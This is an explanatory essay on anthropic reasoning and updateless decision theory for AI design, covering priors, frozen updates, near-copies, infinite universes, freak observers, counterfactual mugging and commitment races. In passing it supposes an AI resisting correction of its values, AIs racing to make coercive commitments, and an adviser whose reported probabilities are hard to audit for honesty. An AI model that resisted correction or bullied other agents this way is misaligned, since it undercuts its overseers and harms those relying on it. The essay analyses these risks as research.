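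Armstrong's paper also presents an "indifferent" agent, designed to have no motive to manipulate changes to its values. A developer who could build one could correct average values after noticing their effects. Without such a design, she would need to choose between totals and averages, and specify what "my user" refers to when there are copies, before the AI had any stake in the answer.

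## What else can two updateless AIs disagree about?

Even after a developer settles those questions, two AIs that have identical values and follow UDT can act differently. In the formula V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π), their shared values fix only U(w, π), which is what each history is worth. The developer still has to choose the prior P(w), whether it covers mathematical facts as well as physical ones, when the AI stops revising it, and which other programs the AI treats as running its own procedure. In an infinite universe, the sum may not exist.

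### Weighting worlds by simplicity

Everyone agrees that Beauty's coin is fair, which gives her a prior, but an AI isn't given prior probabilities for whole universes. One popular proposal is to give simpler universes more weight. If you feed random zeros and ones to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, the chance that the string begins with a particular n-bit program is 1/2ⁿ. A universe that a 100-bit program can generate therefore gets roughly 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 110 bits. This weighting is called the universal distribution.

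Wei Dai once used the universal distribution for anthropic reasoning too, in a view called UDASSA ("universal distribution + absolute self-selection assumption"). Under UDASSA, an observer reasons as if their current moment of experience were drawn at random from all moments of experience, with each moment weighted by the distribution. The wiki page *UDASSA* quotes Dai as saying that this was his main approach to anthropics until he gave it up in favour of UDT.

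He explained why in two messages to a mailing list. In the first, *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai, 2007), a mad scientist has scanned your brain and holds you in a simulation. He throws a fair ten-sided die and asks whether it landed on 0. If you answer correctly, he will support your family. If the die landed on 0, he makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer. Across the ten equally likely results there are 100 instances of you, and the die landed on 0 for 91 of them, so the sampling assumption makes you 91% confident of 0. Dai would still answer "no", because that answer supports his family in nine results out of ten, and the number of copies makes no difference to his family.

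Readers of Dai's later repost, *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*, disagreed about the 91%. One thought it was a correct belief about what you will see but irrelevant to the answer you should give. Another pointed out that a program needs extra bits to specify which copy you are. Picking out one copy among 91 takes about 6.5 bits, which cuts each copy's weight to 1/91 and brings the probability back to 10%. Neither reply undermines Dai's argument, because "no" is the better answer whichever figure is right.

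The second message, *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (Dai, 2007), is about the universal distribution itself. There are infinitely many universal Turing machines, and a program that is short on one can be long on another. Dai could not see what would justify choosing one machine over the rest. Any two machines give weights that differ by at most a fixed factor, but that factor can be large. If one needs a 30-bit program to imitate the other, the weights can differ by a factor of about a billion.

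Much smaller differences could change what an AI does. The AI in the Doomsday example put the chance of an early end at 1%. Suppose a second AI uses a machine on which the early-ending history is five bits shorter, relative to the alternative. Its odds of an early end are 32 times as high, 32:99 instead of 1:99, or a probability of about 24%. The first AI takes a precaution if the loss it would prevent is more than 100 times the loss it would cause. The second takes it if the ratio is more than about four. The two AIs have the same values and evidence, and UDT gives no grounds for calling either mistaken.

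Dai also objected that computation is only a small part of mathematics. The universal distribution gives no weight to a world containing a device that no program could imitate. A world with no weight doesn't affect the value of any policy, so no observation could make a UDT agent act as though it lived there. Dai worried that people would program the assumption of a computable world into an AI, which would then deny non-computable phenomena forever. He tried weighting worlds by the length of their description in set theory instead, but he still had to choose among formal systems and could imagine things that none of them would cover.

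Bruno Marchal, another member of the list, replied that even a simple formal system for arithmetic can prove that non-computable things exist. But an AI could prove that theorem and still give no weight to the possibility that a device in the laboratory produces non-computable answers. Any finite record of the device's answers could have come from an ordinary program, so the AI could refuse indefinitely to rely on a device that had never been wrong. This would harm the AI only if such devices are possible, and there is no sign that they are.

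Dai concluded that an agent that no longer treats itself as a random sample from a population doesn't need an objective measure. Its weights can be subjective and express how much it cares about each outcome. This explains why two UDT agents may reasonably have different priors, but it does little to help a developer choose one. If she picks badly, the AI will have no more reason to accept a correction than if she had given it the wrong values.

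### When the AI stops updating

UDT's prior is supposed to date from before the AI considered its own existence, but a real AI might reason for a while before it becomes updateless. Suppose a server starts one instance of an AI in slot 1 if a coin lands heads, and two instances, in slots 1 and 2, if it lands tails. Each instance first applies SIA, which gives tails a probability of 2/3. It then rewrites itself to follow UDT, with its current beliefs as the prior.

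Someone now offers every instance the coupon that pays £1 after tails. With total values, buying at price x is worth

⅔ · 2(1 − x) − ⅓ · x = 4/3 − 5x/3

The instance pays up to £4/5, but it would pay only up to £2/3 if it had kept the coin's original probability of 1/2. It has counted the second instance twice, once in its prior and once in the effects of its policy, as an agent that combines EDT with SIA does.

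Freezing the belief makes matters worse if the instances then learn their slot numbers. An AI that still updated by SIA would go back to 1/2 on learning that it was in slot 1, and would pay at most 50p. The frozen AI keeps its belief of 2/3. Each world has one instance in slot 1, so buying there at price x is worth ⅔(1 − x) − ⅓x, and the AI pays up to 67p. If the operators started slot 1 before tossing the coin, the AI would still pay up to 67p for a £1 ticket on a fair coin.

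The same mistake can affect decisions with much higher stakes. If the AI that used SSA to reach a 91% probability of an early end, and then froze that probability, also averages over all AI instances, it applies the factor of 1,000 twice, once through its prior and once through its values. It will then accept any precaution that sacrifices less than about 99.99% of the loss it prevents. An inspector who checked only its utility function and its decision procedure would find nothing wrong with either.

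The obvious remedy is to use a prior from before any anthropic update. That is easy to do for a coin toss, but harder when an AI takes its starting beliefs from human writing, because people's estimates of how long humanity will last, or how many civilisations exist, may already depend on an anthropic argument. Someone would have to find out how people arrived at each estimate before the AI could safely use it.

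The moment at which an AI becomes updateless also matters for ordinary evidence, as a problem called counterfactual mugging shows. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the AI for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the AI $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have paid after tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so an AI that became updateless before the toss pays. An AI that became updateless an hour after seeing tails refuses, because its prior assigns heads zero probability.

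*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent problem that doesn't need a predictor. Alice receives a High or Low card, which she may show. To put numbers on it, suppose another player then states a probability that the card is High, and Alice pays a fine in dollars equal to the square of that probability. If her card is Low, she can show it and pay nothing. But if she always shows Low cards, hiding a card reveals that it is High, so she pays $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, the other player can only say 1/2, and she pays 25 cents every time. An agent that chooses its policy before the deal never shows its card, while one that becomes updateless after seeing a Low card shows it.

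These examples favour an early moment, but *Embedded Agency* also warns that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations. A developer who chooses an earlier prior runs less risk of including an anthropic update, but that prior also reflects less knowledge of the situations the policy must cover.

### Agents that are almost copies

UDT requires an AI to find every place where its procedure runs, which is easy if all the instances are identical. Armstrong gives an example in which they differ. One or two agents devoted to the same cause are offered the coupon, and each has an independent 50% chance of liking its colour enough to value the coupon at 5p above its face value. Neither benefits from the other's enjoyment of the colour.

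Suppose each agent believes that both will decide alike. An agent indifferent to the colour buys below 67p, as before. An agent that likes the colour gets an extra 5p however the coin lands, so buying is worth 1.05 − 3x/2, and the agent buys below 70p.

| Price | Agent that likes the colour | Agent that doesn't | Is "both decide alike" self-confirming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 67p | Buys | Buys | Yes |
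| 67p to 70p | Buys | Refuses | No |
| Above 70p | Refuses | Refuses | Yes |

Between 67p and 70p, the belief is false whenever the agents' tastes differ, so they can't adopt it as a linking and each must judge its own coupon separately. Even an agent that likes the colour would then pay at most 55p, so both refuse. Armstrong gives a slightly wider range, up to about 72p. He notes that the agents behave alike within this range only because neither assumes that they will.

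Armstrong also asks whether the agents should decide before or after they discover their tastes. At a price of 69p, the rule "buy only if you like the colour" gains 0.75p on average when judged before an agent knows its taste. But an agent that already knows it likes the colour, and still gives each side of the coin a probability of 1/2, expects to lose 6.25p by following the same rule. Its calculation doesn't account for the rule applying twice as often after tails, when there are two agents who might like the colour. A developer writing one rule for both agents would write it before either had a taste.

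How much an AI will risk can depend on which instances it counts as copies of itself. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be running alone or alongside 999 other instances, nine of the same version and 990 older. A gamble earns £1 for each instance that takes it if there are 1,000 instances, and loses £L if the AI is alone. If the AI values the total earned by all instances and thinks only its own version decides as it does, it will risk up to £10. If it thinks the older versions do too, it will risk up to £1,000.

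Shared code is not enough to link two agents' decisions. Armstrong points out that selfish and altruistic philosophers who both use ADT are not linked, because they would decide differently even if they all believed their decisions were linked. By the same reasoning, retraining some instances to have new values could remove them from the group that the other instances count as linked to themselves.

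Two updateless AIs with identical code and values may still fail to cooperate. In *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*, two UDT agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and one has vastly more computing time. While deciding, the agent with more time may simulate the other and learn its answer. It can then defect, since nothing it does will change an answer it already knows. Dai's tentative solution, UDT2, has an agent choose what program to turn itself into and when. Both agents could become a program that simulates the two originals and cooperates only if both would have made the same change within a time limit, so thinking for longer would bring no advantage. Dai writes that he is not very happy with the idea.

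Agents that differ may also want different deals. Suppose two AIs from different developers will get 1 each if they don't cooperate. Under plan A, the first AI gets 6 and the second gets 3. Under plan B, these payoffs are reversed. If both AIs assume that they will either follow plan A or not cooperate, each does better by following plan A, so the assumption is self-confirming. The same is true of plan B. ADT doesn't tell the AIs which plan to adopt.

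Armstrong leaves this problem open by assuming that dissimilar agents already have an agreed way to divide the gains. Two AIs managing neighbouring power grids in a shortage could both want to share supplies and still fail to prevent blackouts, because each reasoned from the plan that favoured its own customers. Each would also have an incentive to commit to its plan first.

### Infinitely many observers

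An infinite universe could contain infinitely many observers, and SSA and SIA would then both fail. SSA relies on picking an observer at random with equal chances, which is impossible with infinitely many observers because the chances would add up to zero if each were zero and to more than 1 otherwise. SIA favours worlds in proportion to their number of observers, so it assigns probability 1 to the universe being infinite and provides no way to compare one infinite universe with another.

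SIA can fail even when every possible world is finite. Suppose the first possible world has a probability of 1/2 and contains 4 observers, the second has a probability of 1/4 and contains 16, and each later world has half the probability and four times the observers of the one before. SIA weights each world by its probability times its number of observers, which gives 2, 4, 8 and so on. These weights have no finite total, so they can't be scaled to sum to 1 as probabilities must.

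Armstrong's claim that ADT can handle infinities is correct if the agents have bounded utilities. Every history's utility then falls within fixed limits, so every policy's expected utility is finite.

His alternative condition, that there are finitely many options, doesn't seem to be enough without a bound. Suppose an AI with total values faces the same list of worlds and can give every observer either £1 or £2. The expected total is infinite either way, so the formula can't rank £2 above £1, although everyone would prefer £2. Having finitely many options does solve a different problem, in which there is always a better option and so no best one.

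A bound ensures that each infinite world has a value, but it doesn't determine what that value is. Suppose one person in a million suffers in one infinite universe and everyone else is happy, while in another the proportions are reversed. Both contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many suffering people, so an AI can't tell which is better by counting them. It could compare the proportions within a growing sphere, but the result may depend on how the sphere is extended. It could give less weight to distant people, but then someone's importance would depend on where she lived. Weighting people by how easily a program can pick them out, as UDASSA does, also keeps the total finite, but then a copy that happened to be picked out by a short program would count for far more than one that needed a long program.

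These choices could matter a great deal. If an AI with total values gives any probability to an infinite world in which each option has infinite value, every option's expected value is infinite, and the AI has no basis for saving eight billion people rather than letting them die. An AI whose utility rises towards a maximum as the number of happy lives increases avoids this problem unless it is certain that the universe is infinite. In infinite worlds its utility is at the maximum whatever it does, so only finite worlds affect its choice. Even if it gives finite worlds a probability of just 1%, it acts as though the universe were finite and saves the eight billion.

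### Facts the AI could work out

Counterfactual mugging used a physical coin. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post, discusses a version by Dai that uses a mathematical fact instead, such as whether the millionth digit of pi is even. The AI's designer can't calculate the digit when she writes the program, but the AI can by the time the predictor makes its offer. If the digit is even, the predictor asks for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays $10,000, provided the AI would have paid had the digit been even.

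The designer considers even and odd equally likely, so she values the policy of paying at $4,950, as before. She would therefore write an AI that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even. An AI that updates on its own calculations refuses to pay, because it knows that the world where it would have won $10,000 was never possible.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) suggests that an AI should keep a "logical prior" inherited from its less powerful creators and refuse to calculate certain things. But if someone offers it a straightforward bet on the digit, it should calculate the digit. With a $100 stake at even odds, it would win $100 every time by calculating, whereas guessing would win nothing on average.

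The straightforward bet is different because its payoff doesn't depend on what the AI would have done if the digit had been different. The same is true of most decisions that an AI bases on calculations. An AI that is updateless about mathematics can still be a competent engineer, because building a bridge only if the calculations show that it will stand is a better policy than ignoring the calculations.

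A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objected that the problem isn't well defined. If the digit is odd, there is no answer to what the AI would have done after verifying that it was even, because checking would have shown that it was odd. We could imagine that the AI's check malfunctioned, but then the AI would have to doubt its own reasoning. The objection is serious if the predictor has to simulate a correct calculation, but weaker if the predictor can read the AI's code and see that the AI pays whenever it has a proof that the digit is even.

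The objection concerns the gap that Soares and Fallenstein found in UDT, which lacks an account of what would follow if a program chose a policy other than the one it actually chooses. They were not sure that a satisfactory account existed.

*Logical Induction* (2016) filled part of the gap with a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit them. But the paper describes its algorithm as impractical and says that the algorithm does not make decisions. An AI could use such a method to give the digit a probability of 1/2, but it would still need to know whether to keep acting on that probability after calculating the answer.

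This choice could affect whether AIs keep a high-stakes agreement. Suppose two AIs each run a hospital's equipment, and a long calculation will show which AI has a fatal design fault. They think each is equally likely to have it. The faulty AI's hospital will lose 100 lives without help, and the other AI can prevent this by giving up resources that would have saved 10 lives at its own hospital. If they agree in advance to help each other, each expects to lose 5 lives on average instead of 50. But once the calculation is finished, the AI with the sound design knows that it could never have been the one in need. If it is updateless about coins but not about mathematics, and nothing else binds it to the agreement, it keeps its resources and the 100 patients die.

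A developer might therefore prefer an AI that is updateless about mathematics too, but an AI that can rewrite itself may not stay that way. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time, and sketches some basic results for several versions of UDT. Earlier work required an agent to prove that its actions met some standard. Löb's theorem was an obstacle to this because it limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. The agents in *Understanding Trust* maximise expected utility instead.

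## Can an AI that does not update on its existence still learn about the universe?

UDT and ADT do not use self-locating probabilities, but scientists may need such probabilities to test any theory on which the universe is very large. Bostrom (2002) argued in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* that in a large enough universe somebody makes every possible observation. The fact that somebody made a particular observation would then not be evidence for anything.

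Bostrom's main example is black holes, which emit matter at random as they evaporate. Any one black hole has a tiny chance of emitting a human brain in any given state, including the state of someone who has just read a thermometer. Random collisions in a gas cloud could in principle produce the same brain. If there are infinitely many black holes, every such brain is certain to appear somewhere. Bostrom calls these brains freak observers.

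Suppose one theory puts the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 kelvin, the value astronomers measure, and a rival theory puts it at 3.1. Both imply a very large universe. Somebody certainly observes 2.7 under either theory, because even if the rival is true, some freak observer has the illusion of doing so. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the evidence. That ratio is 1 here, so the measurement favours neither theory. The same argument applies to chemistry and medicine, and to the astronomical evidence that the universe is large.

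Assuming that one's instruments work doesn't help, because random processes also produce working thermometers and pockets of space where the radiation is unusually cold. So even if the rival theory is true, somebody correctly measures 2.7 kelvin.

Bostrom's remedy is to treat the evidence as "we observe 2.7" and to apply SSA. Freak observers are a tiny minority, so nearly everyone who measures the temperature gets 2.7 if the first theory is true, and almost nobody does if the rival is true. He illustrates this with three people in separate rooms. A fair coin decides whether two have black beards and one has a white beard, or the reverse. Someone who looks in a mirror and sees a black beard should be two-thirds confident that black beards are in the majority. This inference uses SSA to get from the share of people with black beards to a probability about the coin.

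If science depends on updating on one's own existence, an AI that does not do this might learn nothing from its data, however much it has.

### Using everything one remembers

*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) rejects both SSA and SIA as ad hoc. In full non-indexical conditioning, you update on the fact that someone exists with all of your memories, but not on the fact that this person is you. The memories include seemingly irrelevant details, such as your hair colour and your opinion of rice pudding, which matter because together they make you almost certainly unique.

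Let ε be the tiny chance that any one observer has all your other memories, and suppose that a fraction f of the N observers in the universe read 2.7. The chance that somebody has your memories, including a reading of 2.7, is then about ε × f × N. This chance is far higher under the theory that makes the reading common, so the reading supports that theory. The calculation doesn't require choosing a reference class.

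Neal's method works only if you are unlikely to have a duplicate. For humans, this is safe to assume in any universe of moderate size. Even if each neuron stored only one bit, the number of possible sets of memories would have about 30 billion digits, while Neal generously estimates that the observable universe contains 10^42 observers. He admits that his method fails in an infinite universe, where everyone has duplicates. For now he recommends ignoring the infinity, because he doubts that regions so far away can matter to conclusions about our own region.

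Bostrom's problem arises for humans only in an unimaginably large universe, but it can arise for an AI whose duplicates run on a few servers. Suppose a developer runs 100 copies of an AI that are identical except for what a sensor shows them. Theory A implies that 90 copies see red and 10 see green, and theory B implies the reverse. Some copy sees red on either theory, so full non-indexical conditioning gives a copy that sees red no reason to prefer A.

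### How a policy learns

An updateless AI can learn from the sensor without asking which copy it is. Suppose that A and B are equally probable beforehand, and that every copy may take a bet that wins £1 if A is true and loses £L if B is true. The AI values the copies' total winnings. The policy "bet on A after seeing red" is worth

½ × 90 × £1 − ½ × 10 × £L = £45 − £5L

The AI therefore bets whenever L is below 9. An ordinary Bayesian who saw red would be 90% confident of A and would also risk up to £9 to win £1.

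The weight on A stays at 1/2 throughout. Red is informative because the response to red takes effect in 90 places if A is true and in only 10 if B is true. The 10 copies that see red under B are in the same position as freak observers. They will lose their bets, and an AI following this policy accepts those losses because few copies bear them. By the same reasoning, astronomers who read 2.7 should design their next instrument for 2.7.

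Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* notes that in normal problems, updating on evidence and choosing a policy in advance lead to the same behaviour. In the sensor example, however, this agreement depends on the two theories implying equal populations. Suppose B implies 100,000 copies, a thousand times as many as A. One copy in ten still sees red under B, but that is now 10,000 copies. The AI's response to red then depends on whether it cares about the total or the average.

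| What the AI values | Bet after red, equal populations | Bet after red, B's population 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Total winnings of all copies | 9 to 1 on A | 111 to 1 on B |
| Average winnings of all copies | 9 to 1 on A | 9 to 1 on A |
| Average winnings of the copies that see red | Even odds | Even odds |

The AI with total values still learns. Without looking at the sensor, it would bet on B at 1,000 to 1, and seeing red divides those odds by nine. Four independent red readings would make it favour A at about 6.6 to 1. Even if B's population were a trillion times A's, 13 red readings would be enough in principle.

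In practice, readings are rarely that independent. Neal points out that the chance of fraud, incompetence or misleading luck in an experiment is much greater than one in a trillion. A faulty sensor that shows red once can just as easily show it 13 times. Further readings may therefore do little to persuade the AI, as with the Presumptuous Philosopher.

The AI in the last row of the table never learns from the colour. Some copies see red whichever theory is true, and the AI cares only about how those copies do on average, so it always treats A and B as equally good bets. This is Bostrom's problem, caused here by the AI's values. If an AI cares only about its exact copies, defined as those with the same evidence after the experiment, it can't learn from experiments in which every possible result is seen by somebody.

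A developer can fix this by having the AI care about all the copies that were identical before they looked at the sensor. That gives the second row of the table. *Preprints*, an annotated list of papers on anthropic reasoning, summarises a similar proposal about probabilities that Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin made in 2008. Their ideal reference class contains all observers with identical information. An experiment splits this class into groups that see different results, and the relative sizes of the groups give the probabilities.

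### When freak observers are the majority

Bostrom's remedy relies on freak observers being rare, but some leading cosmological models imply that they will eventually far outnumber ordinary ones. On such a model, SSA with a reference class of all observers makes it likely that you are a freak observer, with false memories of a life and of the evidence for the model. But if your memories are false, you have no reason to believe the model.

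A policy calculation avoids much of this difficulty. A brain that forms by chance in empty space and dissolves a moment later can't build a bridge or collect on a bet, so its choices have almost no consequences. Even if a million such brains decide to strengthen imaginary bridges for every engineer who decides to strengthen a real one, the policy's value comes almost entirely from the engineers. An updateless AI can therefore act as though its surroundings are real without first showing that they probably are.

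This works only if the AI cares about lasting effects in the world. If it cared about the quality of momentary experiences, the million brains would dominate its calculation.

The updateless answer is also incomplete for the infinite universe Bostrom began with, because if infinitely many observers see red under both theories, counting them can't tell the theories apart. Bostrom sets this problem aside by assuming a finite number of observers. *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (2017) develops a Bayesian framework meant to cover infinite populations and to make sense of how cosmologists already reason about them. An updateless AI would need a similar framework.

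### What an AI adviser could report

Many people will want an AI's opinion more than its decisions. Suppose a government asks an AI that has seen red how probable theory A is, in the case where B has the larger population. The AI's calculation gives A a weight of 1/2, but that is useless because it would be the same after a thousand red readings. The bets the AI would accept do reflect the evidence, but they don't give it a single number to report, because they correspond to a probability for A of 0.9% if it has total values and 90% if it has average values.

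Training the AI to make accurate forecasts doesn't remove the ambiguity. As with scoring Beauty's guesses, the developer has to decide whether to add up the copies' penalties or average them. If each penalty is the copy's squared error, adding the penalties trains the AI to answer 0.9% after red, while averaging them trains it to answer 90%.

The effect on a question about extinction could be serious. Suppose the ordinary evidence gives humanity a 2% chance of dying out soon. About 100 billion people will ever have lived if it does, and 10 trillion if it doesn't. An AI with total values bets on extinction as though the chance were 2%. An AI with average values bets as though it were 67%, because it values money more in a smaller population. A minister who heard "67%" would naturally take it as a forecast, and might spend a large part of the budget on shelters. But the AI would know nothing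 about wars or diseases that she didn't, and she might care about the total rather than the average.

The AI would be more useful if it gave her the 2% and the two population figures, and explained how the best decision depends on her values. For most questions a single number is enough. Whether it rains tomorrow doesn't affect the number of observers, so an AI can report a 30% chance of rain whatever its values.

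Such an AI may be harder to check for honesty. Auditors would normally compare what an AI tells people with what it believes. Under UDT, the AI chooses its answers, like its other actions, for their consequences. When an answer depends on how many observers exist, there may be no separate belief to compare it with.

### Does an agent need beliefs as well?

In his thesis, *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) argues that SIA is better than SSA. In the informal essays that preceded it, he suggests that people who worry about departing from their own earlier plans can adopt an updateless decision theory, but he warns them not to abandon epistemology. When he wonders whether the universe contains vast numbers of his copies, he wants to know what is true, not which bets to accept. He thinks a theory stated only in terms of policies can blur distinctions such as the one between believing that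 a dog exists and loving it. He adds that people often need some picture of the world before they can decide how to bet.

Neal's criticism of SSA suggests a stronger version of this complaint. He argues that if the choice of a reference class reflects anything, it reflects an ethical judgement, and that ethical judgements shouldn't affect what we believe about facts. By that standard, an adviser that answers 0.9% or 90% depending on its values is unreasonable. A supporter of ADT can accept Neal's premise and reply that both numbers summarise which bets are worth taking and are not beliefs about facts.

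*Anthropics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that we should reason in terms of decisions and not use anthropic probabilities at all. One argument for this is that a developer can test whether a policy loses money over a thousand runs, but can't test a self-locating belief.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* replies with the case of someone who makes only one decision in her life. Nobody could test her beliefs with repeated bets, yet it seems wrong to conclude that she has no reason to believe one thing over another. The post also argues that supporters of decision-only reasoning are selective, because they use standards such as simplicity to choose a prior but reject such standards, without a principled reason, when choosing how to update. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to rely only on testable decisions, since two updateless AIs with different priors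 can each regard their own choices as the best possible.

If a developer compromised by letting an AI use self-locating beliefs to answer questions but not to make decisions, anthropic errors could still do harm, because people act on the answers. If the AI came to accept SSA, with all humans as the reference class, it too would raise the estimated chance of extinction from 2% to 67%. Even if the AI ignored that figure in its own decisions, the minister could still order the drastic measures that its policy was meant to prevent.

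## Can others exploit an AI that keeps its commitments?

An updateless AI can do without self-locating probabilities because it never drops a possible world from its calculation. Even when Beauty knows it is Tuesday, she still counts the heads world. This does no harm with the coupon, because nothing in the heads world depends on what she does on Tuesday. But suppose someone in the heads world would pay her according to how she would have behaved on Tuesday. She would then accept a loss in the world she knows she is in for the sake of a world she knows is not real, and other people could try to exploit this.

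### Paying for a prize that can no longer come

Counterfactual mugging is the standard example. A UDT agent pays $100 after the coin lands tails because the policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss, even though the agent can no longer win the $10,000 prize for heads.

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) calls the predictor Omega, makes it perfectly honest, and rules out the usual reasons for paying. A player who knew about the game beforehand could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if she refused to pay, but Omega describes the game only after the coin has landed. Omega will also never return, so paying doesn't earn the player a useful reputation.

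A commenter gives a more familiar example. A company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize. Only two tickets remain, and one of them must win. You aren't home, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100. Many people would feel they owed him the money, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But another reader points out that you will see Bob again and may want similar favours from him. Without that prospect, the case for paying is much less obvious.

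In a symmetrical version, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent that pays is certain to gain $9,900, and one that refuses gets nothing. This seems to make a stronger case for paying, but an agent could pay just because it knows it would make the same choice on either result. The example therefore doesn't show that an agent should make sacrifices for a world it knows is not real.

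According to LessWrong's summary of the problem, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would agree to pay if Omega regularly made such offers. A developer is in a similar position. She writes the AI's policy before any coin has landed, and if she expects the AI to meet many honest predictors, she should want it to pay.

### The fraud who always asks

The problem stipulates that Omega is honest, but a real AI would have to estimate who was asking. Let c be the prior probability that the asker is a genuine predictor. Otherwise the asker is a fraud who tosses no coin and always asks for $100. The policy of paying is then worth

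$4,950c − $100(1 − c) = $5,050c − $100

The AI therefore pays whenever c is above about 2%.

The request makes the asker even less likely to be genuine, because a genuine predictor asks for money only half the time, while a fraud always does. If c is 2%, someone who updated on the request would put the chance of a genuine predictor at about 1%. An AI at the threshold therefore hands over $100 even though the asker is about 99% likely to be a fraud and even a genuine predictor would give it nothing back.

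A fraud can also promise a larger prize. If the prize is X dollars, the AI pays when c is above 200/(X + 100), so a promised prize of $1 million lowers the threshold to 0.02%. The AI is safe from inflated promises only if its prior gives larger promises a correspondingly lower probability of being true.

Evidence about the asker can still change what the AI does. Suppose that genuine predictors always show a signed record of past payments, and that one fraud in a hundred can forge one. The policy "pay only on seeing a record" is worth $4,950c − $1(1 − c), so the AI would follow it as long as c is above about 0.02%. Only frauds lack a record, so the AI refuses to pay anyone without one.

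The result of the toss doesn't affect the AI's choice in the same way, because Omega's payment after heads depends on how the AI would respond to tails. A fraud could claim that the missing record is also part of the test, and that after heads he would have paid only an AI willing to trust him without one. The AI then needs a prior probability for that claim too.

Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* raised a similar objection with "No-mega", who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the AI expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p, so it should pay only if p is below about 33%. One reply was that another being might just as easily reward people who pay, so the two possibilities cancel. They do if the AI's prior weights them equally, which UDT doesn't guarantee.

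Another reply was that you should commit to paying only in the exact situation described, not to paying anyone who asks. That is sensible, but a fraud will try to make his request look like that situation. This may be easier to do to an AI than to a person, because a fraud who gets a copy of the AI can test thousands of messages on it in private and send only the one that works.

The request need not be for money. One commenter imagined Omega asking for fifteen murders because it would have revealed how to build safe AI if the coin had landed heads. Another answered that anyone who seems to receive such an offer is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. An AI should likewise consider that its sensors may be faulty or the message forged, since both are much more common than honest predictors making such requests. If its prior doesn't reflect this, keeping its commitments could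 make it dangerous.

### Racing to commit first

Commitments can also cause trouble between AIs that never lie to each other. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they make threats whenever they expect to benefit, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats.

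Suppose two AIs must divide 10 units of a resource. Each makes a demand, and if the demands add up to more than 10, both get nothing. An AI can either commit to demanding 9 or wait and accept whatever the other leaves. If both wait, each gets 5.

| | Second AI waits | Second AI commits to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| First AI waits | 5 each | 1 for the first, 9 for the second |
| First AI commits to 9 | 9 for the first, 1 for the second | Nothing for either |

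Let q be the probability that the other AI commits. Committing is worth 9(1 − q), and waiting is worth 5(1 − q) + q. An AI does better by committing unless it is at least 80% confident that the other will commit too. If each puts q at 50%, each expects 4.5 units from committing and only 3 from waiting, so both commit and get nothing.

An AI that predicts another agent's commitment is in the same position as one that has seen it, because its best response is to take what is left. The first to commit in time therefore doesn't necessarily win the race, and intelligence can be a disadvantage. For example, a person who couldn't simulate a superintelligent AI might demand 9 units from it, confident that it would foresee the demand and settle for 1.

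*The Commitment Races problem* compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. An AI that expects to bargain may want to do this before it has thought much about the other side, because further thought might reveal a commitment by the other side that it would give in to. But the earlier it commits, the less it knows about what it is committing to.

If the AI learned everything and then decided which facts to use, its decision would depend on what it had learned, and an opponent could take advantage of that. A defender of UDT can reply that information never hurts an agent that has already chosen a response to every possible observation. This is true of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, but a real AI has to work out its responses as it goes along, and in doing so it may discover what the other side will do.

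Even AIs that want to be fair can conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but use different definitions of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which makes each side's gain proportional to the most it could have gained.

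These definitions can disagree. Suppose two AIs are dividing 10 units, but the second can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives each AI 5 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first twice as much as the second, about 6.7 units against 3.3. If each AI commits to the standard that favours it, their demands total about 11.7 units, which is more than there is to divide, so neither gets anything and each believes the other was the bully.

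Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early acts on an AI before it is intelligent enough to foresee the danger. He adds that people can't easily make lifelong commitments at will, whereas an AI might do so by changing its code. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything. He isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing them.

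*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that superintelligent AIs could avoid commitment races by not simulating each other until they had committed. The author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. He still thought his method might work in a more limited way, by keeping a small overlap between two demands from leading to disaster.

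### Threats and unfair offers

Refusing to give in to threats can protect an AI if others can predict that it will refuse. Suppose an attacker can do $2 million of damage to a system that an AI runs, and considers demanding $100,000 to leave it alone. Preparing the threat would cost him a little, so if he knows that the AI never pays, he has no reason to make it.

But some attackers may go ahead even if the AI's policy is to refuse, perhaps from spite or because they have misjudged it. Let b be the prior probability that this attacker is one of them. A policy of paying costs $100,000 against either kind of attacker, and a policy of refusing costs b × $2 million on average. Refusing is therefore better if b is below 5%.

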